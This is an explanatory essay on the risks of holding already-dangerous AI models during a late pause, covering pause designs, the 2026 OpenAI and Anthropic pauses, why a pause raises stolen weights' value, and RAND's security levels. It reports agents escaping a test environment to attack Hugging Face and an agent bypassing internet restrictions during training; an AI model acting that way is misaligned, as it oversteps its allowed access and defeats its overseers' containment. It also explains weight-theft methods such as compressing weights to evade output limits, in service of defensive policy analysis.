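# Risks of holding already-dangerous AI models through a late pause

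## What a pause stops, and which models are already dangerous

A pause on AI development is a halt to making more capable AI models, either chosen by companies or ordered by a government. The idea has supporters inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Proposals differ on when a pause should begin, how long it should last and who would enforce it. They also differ on what happens to the models that already exist when it starts, which is easier to overlook.

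A pause stops developers from building new models but leaves existing ones in place. These remain on the developers' servers, behind the products their customers use and, where a developer has published a model's files, on the disks of everyone who downloaded them. If no existing model can do great harm, people can keep using them while researchers and governments make use of the extra time. If one can, the danger is present from the start of the pause, and each year that passes is another in which someone could steal the model, misuse it or build on it. *Holding risk* is the chance, per year of a pause, that an existing model leads to catastrophe. An *early pause* begins before any existing model is catastrophically dangerous, and a *late pause* begins when such models already exist.

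### Training a model and running one

A large AI model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* sets those numbers. The developer starts from random values and runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). After each batch of data, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. A stage of reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing software, a program grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work.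 *Fine-tuning* is further training that starts from finished weights, usually on far less data, to add a skill or change the model's behaviour. *Inference* is running the model to get outputs, and it does not change the weights.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, and his figures are orders of magnitude from earlier work. For example, if eight GPUs run one copy of a model that took 10,000 to train, a user needs less than a thousandth of the original hardware, and the original cluster could run 1,250 copies at once.

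The ratio determines who needs monitoring during a pause. Few organisations own a training cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which needs a purpose-built data centre and a large power supply, but a handful of GPUs fits in a server rack in an ordinary office. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models (those that anyone may download) at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. There is also always more than one copy, because developers train a frontier model as many instances spread over different hardware and save numerous checkpoints along the way.

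A few GPUs are only the minimum, though, enough to run one copy of the model. One copy may be enough for someone who wants help with a pathogen, but running thousands of copies to do AI research round the clock would still need a data centre. Barnett makes a similar point about inference scaling, the practice of letting a model run for longer to get better results. If dangerous results take a great deal of computation, perhaps only large clusters can produce them, and those would already be monitored under a pause. He also notes that the sharp distinction between training and inference is a feature of current methods and could weaken. It is already somewhat weaker in RL, where the model has to run, and often use software tools, to produce the attempts it learns from, so halting RL also halts some inference.

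### What a pause can cover

A government or a company can stop four activities separately, and each kind of pause leaves something going.

| The pause forbids | What stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Runs that would produce more capable models | Sale and internal use of every existing model |
| Release | New models reaching customers | Training, and the developer's own use of models it holds back |
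| Internal use | The developer's own work with its strongest models, such as writing research code | Service to customers on released models |
| All inference | Every use of the models in question | Storage of the weights |

Even a halt to all inference leaves the weights on disk, where a thief can copy them or later managers can run them again.

The simplest proposal from AI Futures Project comes close to a *training-only moratorium*, a pause that forbids training more capable models but lets existing ones stay in use. The US government would order a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier capabilities, including in models that companies keep for internal use. It could enforce the order by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any surplus idle, which would be fairly simple to audit. But hardware previously used for training could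 then run existing models, which might well get more use than before. The group points to two further weaknesses. Companies might generate training data early and store it for later, and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

Its milder proposals instead limit how companies use their computing power and their models. One would have companies spend at least, for example, 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which would slow training without ending it. Another would let a company use a model for AI research and development only some months, perhaps nine, after the model finished training. The public would then probably have each new model before the developer's own researchers could use it to help build the next one.

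Barnett describes a stricter, international arrangement. States prohibit training above a set amount of computation, gather all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to get round. Inference on existing models stays legal because, he says, those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If they were, governments would have to detect forbidden uses, such as weapons work or AI research, or verify that chips ran only approved models, and they would have to include small clusters in the system as well as large ones. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. He offers the training limit as a policy for an early pause.

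### The company pauses of 2026

Two developers briefly paused parts of their work in 2026 without any agreement to do so, and their pauses show how these categories divide in practice.

The fullest account of the first is OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, agents (models that pursue tasks through software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer, until August 28 according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*, while smaller training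 runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer-facing products continued throughout.

The second pause was wider. On September 20 an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the live internet found a way to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then, according to a statement reprinted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, described an even broader pause, writing on X that "all inference" for those models remained stopped, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after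 saying its AI agents escaped*.

OpenAI's later wording suggests that Carroll's sentence did not include the service to customers, though read literally it could. The company announced that RL training and "internal inference" had resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of October 23, also distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models. Training resumed without internet access, after teams of OpenAI's agents had tried to break out of the research systems and found flaws that the company then fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI decided never to resume training the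 model behind the September 20 incident, but that decision by itself does nothing to the checkpoints the training run had already produced.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company announced in its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks during training, so pausing them stops some training but does not affect lower-risk training or finished models.

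By November OpenAI was describing pauses as part of its ordinary practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, mentions pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model held back this way is a clear case of stock without release. Customers cannot use it, but the developer has the weights, which would be as useful to a thief as those of any model on sale.

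These pauses lasted days or weeks, covered one company each, and ended when that company judged its own repairs good enough, so they are weak evidence about how a pause of several years among rival states would go. They are better evidence about what a developer chooses to stop when it is free to decide. OpenAI did not announce in either of its pauses that customers would lose a model they already had.

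### What counts as "already dangerous"

Barnett calls an AI system *catastrophically dangerous* if it meets any one of four criteria:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially aid the development of systems that cause such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm directly;
- someone could modify it so that it aids the development of such systems.

Barnett made the definition broad on purpose because he wants to know when governments lose the ability to restrain AI. A model that can do most of the research for a dangerous successor threatens that ability as surely as the successor would. He includes modification because a limit on large training runs does not prevent it. He judged that no existing system met the definition, but his paper's sources run only to June 2026, and that autumn's models were stronger. He also does not quantify "catastrophic"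 or "substantially", so two careful people could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

Developers use narrower criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, rates each model separately in several domains. In the 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

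In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated all three models in the family High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its next flagship, Astra, might reach the higher Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at that level. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

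When a model crosses a developer's threshold, the developer must add safeguards but may then keep running and selling the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. We can therefore infer little from the rating about what other people could do with the weights without OpenAI's monitoring and filters. Barnett's definition instead depends on what a model can do, or could do after further work, regardless of the safeguards around it.

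### Two hard cases

The first case is a model at OpenAI's Critical level in cyber and below every other threshold. Under Barnett's criteria, it is dangerous if the attacks it makes possible amount to a catastrophe. Judging by OpenAI's figure for severe harm, they might, since an attack on a power grid or a payment system could plausibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A pause could therefore count as late because of this model even if the model can't help with a pathogen or with AI research.

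Cyber danger is unusual, however, because defenders can use the same skill. While testing its own defences before the October restart, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much popular web software. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users remained exposed until OpenAI disclosed the flaw and updated versions came out. If defenders find and fix most such flaws before attackers exploit them, a given cyber model becomes somewhat less dangerous as a pause goes on, which is a reason to hope that the risk of holding it falls with time. But this depends on people installing the updates, and a great deal of old software never gets them.

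The other hard case is a model that is harmless until someone fine-tunes it. Sometimes the weights already contain the dangerous ability and the developer has trained the model to refuse requests for it, so the modifier only has to undo the refusals. In other cases the ability is missing, and the modifier has to add it with specialised data that may be hard to get. Barnett's criteria rightly cover both, but they set no limit on how much work counts as modification. Every model therefore qualifies, because enough further training would turn a weak model into a strong one. A sensible reading counts only changes that take far fewer resources than training a dangerous model from scratch, and that a person could make on hardware that isn't monitored under the pause.

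Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 GPUs for 13 weeks, or 130,000 GPU-weeks, and that fine-tuning an existing model to the same level takes 100 GPUs for one week. The fine-tuning uses 1,300 times less computation. A moratorium that counted only the computation in each new run, with a limit near 130,000 GPU-weeks, would allow the fine-tuning. An early pause can therefore become a late one without anyone training a new frontier model, if somebody finds a new way to modify an existing model that takes little computation.

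### Late in one domain, early in another

By the developers' ratings, whether a pause that began in October 2026 would have been late depends on the danger. It would have been late in cybersecurity if the test is OpenAI's Critical level. In biology and chemistry, the answer depends on the threshold chosen. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High, and Anthropic thought one of its models could help capable attackers but could not yet enable them to make novel weapons. A government might reasonably call such a pause late if it worried about known pathogens, or early if it worried only about new ones.

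AI research is the hardest domain to judge. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below High in this domain, which suggests a margin of safety. But between January and August 2026, OpenAI's agents took on more of the implementation and experiments in the company's own research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. It is a matter of judgement whether this is "substantial" aid to developing something dangerous. Barnett adds that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system could set off such development by itself, and that the danger may be less apparent here than with a model that does harm directly. If he is right, governments are more likely to start a late pause by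 mistake in this domain than in the other two.

Even when a model's domains are rated separately, a holder must guard its weights as closely as the most dangerous domain requires. A developer can put filters around a model that it serves, so that a customer gets help with a biology course but not with breaking into a network. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights gets all of the model's abilities without the filters. A pause that is early for AI research may therefore still need the protections of a late one from its first day.

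## Why a pause can make stolen models worth more

How much a stolen model is worth depends on what else the thief could use. If a free model does the same work, the stolen one adds nothing. If a free model will be able to do it in four months, the thief gains a four-month advantage. A pause that delays the free model can extend that advantage to years, which makes the stolen model worth more even though nobody has improved it.

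The argument has four premises: a stolen model normally loses its value fast, a pause slows that loss, a pause also closes the lawful ways of catching up with the leaders, and potential thieves respond to the resulting increase in a stolen model's value. We can check most of these premises with arithmetic and the terms of the pause, but there is little evidence on how thieves would behave.

### Why a stolen model normally loses its value

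Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that a model stays at the top of the group's capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks, and that open models catch up with the leaders within about four months. A state that steals the world's strongest model on its release day can therefore expect to keep that lead for about seven weeks, while a criminal who wants an ability that no open model offers has about four months before open models catch up.

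In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of attackers' reasons, Banerjee suggests that some states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights. But Banerjee doubts that weights are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind. The exception is an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, particularly if it speeds up AI research. A late pause could leave several such models in storage, because developers would have finished them but could not release them.

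Matching an old model also takes less computation over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model's performance with an eighth of the original computation.

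A pause that binds both open and closed developers stops them from producing better models, so a stolen model keeps its lead. But the computation needed to match that model may keep falling. Suppose the pause limits each training run to an eighth of the computation used to train the stolen model. If research on algorithms continued at the old rate, developers could lawfully match the stolen model after two years.

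A pause might even draw new people into that research. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an informal chat with antra, a main contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause. antra argues that few outsiders now work on better architectures or training methods because they expect the leading companies to get there first, and that the work would be worth funding again if those companies stopped. The chat includes no data, but if antra is right, a stolen model would lose value faster than the length of the pause suggests, because outsiders would be advancing AI in the meantime, which supporters of a pause would not welcome.

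A training limit stops a developer that is behind from catching up in the usual way, by training a better model. The developer could still steal one, and inspectors looking for large clusters at work would not detect the theft, because it requires no training run.

### A worked example

Suppose a stolen model is worth the same amount each month that it beats anything else the thief could use. Normally, with open models four months behind, that advantage lasts four months. Now suppose a 20-month pause starts on the day of the theft and also binds developers of open models. Open models stop improving for 20 months, then need another four to catch up. The advantage lasts 24 months, so the theft is worth six times as much.

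More generally, if the thief's best alternative is *g* months behind the stolen model and the pause lasts *P* months, the thief's advantage lasts *g* months without the pause and *P* + *g* months with it. The pause multiplies the stolen model's value by 1 + *P*/*g*.

| Thief's gap | No pause | 6-month pause | 20-month pause | 5-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 8 months (4×) | 22 months (11×) | 62 months (31×) |
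| 4 months | 4 months | 10 months (2.5×) | 24 months (6×) | 64 months (16×) |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months (2×) | 26 months (4.3×) | 66 months (11×) |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months (1.5×) | 32 months (2.7×) | 72 months (6×) |

The four-month gap is Epoch's figure for open models. The six-month gap is roughly how far Chinese models have tended to trail the US leaders, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher's testimony to a US congressional commission. Everything else in the table is illustrative.

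The top row has the largest multiples, but they are misleading because a thief who is only two months behind gains little from each month of use, so even 31 times that gain may be small. If we assume that the monthly value is proportional to the gap, a thief 12 months behind gains six times as much from each month of the pause as one who is two months behind. The danger is therefore greatest when a pause freezes a wide gap. A rival with an equally good model of its own gains nothing from the theft, however long the pause lasts.

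The result also depends on who the pause binds and when the theft happens. If open developers carry on, a criminal's advantage still lasts four months, and a state whose own laboratories carry on will close its gap as fast as before. In the four-month case, a theft five months before a known end date gives an advantage of only nine months.

A thief can accept worse odds when a model is worth more. Suppose a thief would break even on an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success. If the model becomes six times as valuable and the costs of the attempt stay the same, the thief breaks even at 5 per cent. Developers could offset this by using the pause to improve their security, so a more valuable model is not always a more likely target.

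Policies other than a pause can also make stolen models worth more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) to secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the same assumptions, if the lead grew from four months to 24, stolen US weights would be worth six times as much to a Chinese laboratory, even without a pause.

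### Evidence that thieves would respond

Lohn comes closest to giving direct evidence. He told the commission in April 2026 that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently but were growing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in cyber operations, and Anthropic had kept one of them, Mythos, off the open market. Lohn said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. This supports the claim that cutting off lawful access strengthens the motive to steal, although Lohn is inferring that motive from China's situation rather than reporting a decision by its government.

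He also calls China's incentives "mixed". In his account, Chinese companies compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough for many uses, so they have less need for the best one. The government blocks US AI services and discourages reliance on US chips. It also has reason to fear hidden triggers in foreign models, whether stolen or purchased as a service.

US export controls are a partial test because they closed a lawful route to the best chips several years ago. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories responded by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and distilling US models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants stricter controls, so it has a reason to present the evasion as serious. But Lohn also describes smuggling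 worth billions of dollars, and says Google and OpenAI have made similar accusations about distillation.

Neither Lohn nor Anthropic describes a theft of a frontier model's weights. When the lawful route closed, laggards found substitutes that were probably easier than breaking into a developer's servers. A plausible prediction is that they would turn to theft if a pause closed those routes too.

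Espionage outside AI shows that states will go to great lengths to get technology they can't buy. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on AI security, describes how China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter and used them in its own aircraft. The US had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property. A fighter design stays current for far longer than seven weeks, so stealing one is more like stealing an AI model during a pause than while the frontier is moving. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged China almost certain to keep using economic espionage and foreign recruitment to advance its AI. Neither source shows whether a pause would increase these efforts, and the company pauses of 2026 were too short to show it.

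### Rival states

A rival state could use stolen weights to find software flaws, plan military operations or do AI research. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that stole it could speed up its own research as much if it had the chips to run enough copies.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) gives the US about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A treaty that monitored large clusters would leave China much less to use in secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of a proposal for a US–China slowdown, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of world computing power, a thirtieth of China's share in the *Blueprint*. Monitoring would therefore limit what a state could do with stolen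 weights, but a covert project that stole a model would not have to train it and could use all its chips to run it.

Fear of wrecking the agreement might deter a state that values it from stealing a model, if the state expects to be caught. Banerjee describes a way to identify a stolen model. The developer trains the model to react to a secret phrase, then tries the phrase on any suspicious model offered to the public. This works if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but the developer can't test a model that a state runs only on its own servers. antra argues that owners of weapons of mass destruction benefit mostly from letting others know they have them, whereas AI is useful in secret.

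Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a game-theory paper about firms racing towards a disaster. When the firms have little trust in one another, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If each firm can detect quickly enough that the other has carried on, an agreement to stop can hold without outside enforcement. The paper models development rather than theft, but by the same logic, the threat of ending an agreement would probably do little to deter a theft that could stay hidden for years.

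A state might also steal a model as insurance. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. A government that believed this would want a copy of its rival's best model for when the race resumed, even if it didn't run the copy until then. Storing the copy would require few chips, so monitoring chips would not help prevent this.

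### Criminals and terrorists

A criminal group would mostly want a cyber model without its developer's filters. It would need only a few GPUs to run one copy, and it could rent or hijack those. Clark describes an experiment in which researchers built a worm that ran open models on the GPUs of infected machines and used the models to plan its next attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chips that report their location and stop working without a periodic licence. These measures would make smuggled chips less useful but would not stop a criminal from using a legitimate owner's machine.

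The worked example probably overstates a criminal's gain from a cyber model, because the model would lose some value during a pause as defenders fixed the flaws it could find. Lohn warns that these fixes could be slow, since some systems are hard to shut down for an update, and that attackers can study a published patch to learn how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

The monthly calculation fits terrorists poorly, since a group that wants to make a pathogen may need the model for only one project. A pause matters to such a group because it may extend the wait for a suitable free model from a few months to years. Banerjee thinks less capable attackers are unlikely to steal frontier weights themselves and worries more about states, but such attackers could obtain a copy that somebody else had stolen.

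### Companies outside the pause

A company in a country that had not joined the pause could sell access to a stolen model or use it to build a better one. Banerjee argues that selling access would normally fail, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond to the theft of an unreleased model by releasing its best model. A pause on releases would prevent that response. The thief could then be the only seller of the model, though any public sale would give the original developer a chance to identify it.

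A company that used stolen weights to serve many customers, or to run thousands of copies for research, would need a data centre, which would make it easier to find than a criminal gang. But the data centre could be in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asia. US export controls do not prevent this because they cover chip sales but not remote access. A pause with the same gap in its rules would not stop a company from running stolen weights in a third country.

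The weights could also help the company with its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Banerjee expects them to reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents whose contents the thief could extract. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so a stolen model could be most useful as a research assistant.

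### Insiders whose work has ended

A pause could leave researchers with access to a model they are no longer allowed to improve. Some might want to continue the work elsewhere, others might need money, and a few might think that the pause is wrong and that releasing the model would be a public service. Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss a pause, but they describe insiders who would release weights because they believe in open technology, and researchers who travel home to a rival country and face pressure from officials there to hand over confidential ideas. It is reasonable to guess that more researchers would steal models if a pause ended their work, but no source here has data on this.

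An insider can steal a model without having any chips, by copying about a terabyte of data and giving it to someone else. The insider could also release the weights publicly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publishing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to another superpower, because terrorists would have them too and nobody could take them back. Developers can reduce the number of people with access when a pause begins, but some people will still need access to maintain and study the models.

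### Sharing access to weaken the motive

If states steal models because they cannot get comparable ones lawfully, a treaty could give them lawful access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. This suits an early pause, but in a late pause the models most worth stealing are not safe to share.

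A developer could let other countries use a dangerous model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, while keeping the weights. That might satisfy a company that only wanted better software, but it would do less for a government that feared depending on foreign AI. The *Blueprint* warns that states relying on US or Chinese AI risk having their data stolen or their service cut off, and Lohn attributes similar fears to China.

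Under Plan A, the slowdown proposal that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in July 2026, companies would instead share their research, disclosing "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this would weaken the profit motive for making more capable models, since competitors could quickly copy any advance. Thieves would still have a motive to steal the weights, because doing so would save them the cost of training. The same post estimates that the most open version of the plan would protect 90 per cent of model weights, compared with 99.9 per cent if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation.

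Protecting the weights without sharing anything can give rivals more reason to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if a rival can easily steal the winner's model, winning an AI race brings only a short lead and losing is less serious, so both sides have less reason to race. Strong security makes winning and losing matter more. A state that is behind when a long pause begins, with no lawful access to the model and no realistic chance of stealing it, might refuse to join or might start a covert project. Sharing the model would ease its fear of being left behind, but would also create another set of copies and another group of insiders. Joint custody, in which neither state can run the weights alone, is one way to reassure that state without giving either a usable copy.

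## How well model weights can be protected

A developer that stops training still has to protect its finished models from theft, possibly for years. How hard this is depends mostly on the thief. Ordinary good practice keeps out amateurs, and a serious security programme can probably keep out criminals, but states are harder to keep out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND judged that developers could not yet meet its highest standard, a defence against top-priority operations by the most capable states. An industry group working on the problem hopes to make that standard achievable by 2028 or 2029.

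### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff, compromising suppliers and breaking into buildings. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. A company has to defend against all of them, because even excellent software security won't protect the weights if someone bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

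The team sorted attackers into five classes by the money, skill and infrastructure behind an operation, and described a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
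| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, chips that protect weights in use, four independent layers |
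| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are largely good practice that many companies already follow. At SL3, defenders must assume that an attacker may already be inside, as an employee or with an employee's credentials. At SL4, the company has to shrink the systems around the weights until its staff can check everything that remains, often by hand. RAND expects this to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not have considered them.

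Even SL5 does not guarantee that weights are safe. RAND defines it as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, which is weaker than its wording for the other levels. RAND also assumes that the thief is foreign. A developer would find it much harder to protect weights from its own government if that government were willing to use state power against it.

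The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Public evidence can't settle these disputes, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. The levels are therefore based on informed judgement about what should work rather than on measured results.

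### Where developers stand

Developers do not usually say which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security* (May 30), estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. She is well placed to judge because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the AI companies. However, her estimate was informal, and companies may have improved since. She said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers, including laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL2 does not allow this, so at least some companies had not finished SL2.

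OpenAI's most detailed recent account of its security is its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI promised stronger network and access controls across its research systems, tighter confinement of running code, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. It also concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4, so this is a step toward the higher levels, but a list of planned improvements doesn't show which level the company has reached.

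### What SL5 would require

The most complete design for the top security level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 draft from the SL5 Task Force. It is meant to stop an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to work and up to $1 billion. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

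The design places *weight enclaves* inside a network for research and internal use that has no connection to the outside world. The enclaves hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Sensitive operations on the weights need the approval of two people. A hardware limit on how much data can leave the enclave is the last defence, because it still works if an intruder has defeated everything else undetected.

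Nobody outside the organisation can use a model in such a network, because the draft allows no publicly accessible systems in it. RAND's version of SL5 likewise keeps weights offline "except for production use", and RAND called for more research into serving customers at that level. Thiergart asked in her talk whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. A government that orders a training-only moratorium therefore can't assume developers will protect their dangerous models to SL5 while selling access to them. Unless someone finds a way to do both, the government will have to choose between public access and the strongest protection.

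Some of the requirements will take years to meet. The draft calls for buildings with continuous walls, shielding against stray radio signals and controlled entry, similar to the rooms where governments handle secret intelligence. It also requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that this approach, *confidential computing*, would be a major improvement but was not ready for production use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and the commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so a company that waits until it needs them will be too late to influence the chips it can buy.

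Staff are even harder to secure. The draft proposes five tiers of vetting and monitoring, but leaves open whether a private company can investigate its staff well enough to stop a state from recruiting one of them. The company may need government help or new legal powers. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 within six months of deciding to, provided they started on the slow parts well before.

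### Compression and limits on output

Large models are harder to steal because sending a terabyte out of a data centre takes time. A strict limit on outgoing data can slow the transfer enough that defenders are likely to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a thief could weaken this defence by compressing the model first.

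Engineers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically by up to four times. A thief can compress a stolen model further, because the copy only has to work after some extra training to repair it. Researchers compressed a small open model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to about 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression. They then retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much data as its original training used. The repaired model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 56.5 per cent for the original.

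The effect on a frontier model is less certain. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent on the same test after only sevenfold compression, although the team used a twentieth as much data to repair it. The paper's highest figure, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion weights, is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and the team did not fully test what that model could still do. The evidence that large models compress better than small ones is therefore only suggestive, but a careful defender would plan for that possibility.

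Compressing a stolen model helps the thief because a shorter transfer gives the defenders fewer days to notice it. Suppose an output limit would make a full-size copy take 1,000 days to send, and the defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the figure that Brown and colleagues assume. The thief would finish unnoticed 37 per cent of the time. With 16-fold compression, the copy would take 63 days and the thief would succeed 94 per cent of the time. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of noticing to 1 per cent, the success rate would fall to almost zero for the full-size copy and 53 per cent for the compressed one. Defenders should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file on disk.

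How low the limit can be set depends on who uses the model. Brown and colleagues imagine a text service that sends ten pages a day to each of 100 million users. By their figures, it would send out about 3 terabytes a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes they assume for the weights of a model like GPT-4. A limit high enough to serve all those users can't do much by itself to protect the weights. But if the same model served only 200 researchers at ten pages a day each, it would need to send out only 6 megabytes a day. At that rate, even a copy of the weights compressed 100-fold would take more than 16 years to send.

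This may be why RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some said the limits were very useful and caused little inconvenience, while others said they were ineffective and harmed legitimate use. Both groups could be right if they had different models in mind. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so SL5 requires guards and supervised access too.

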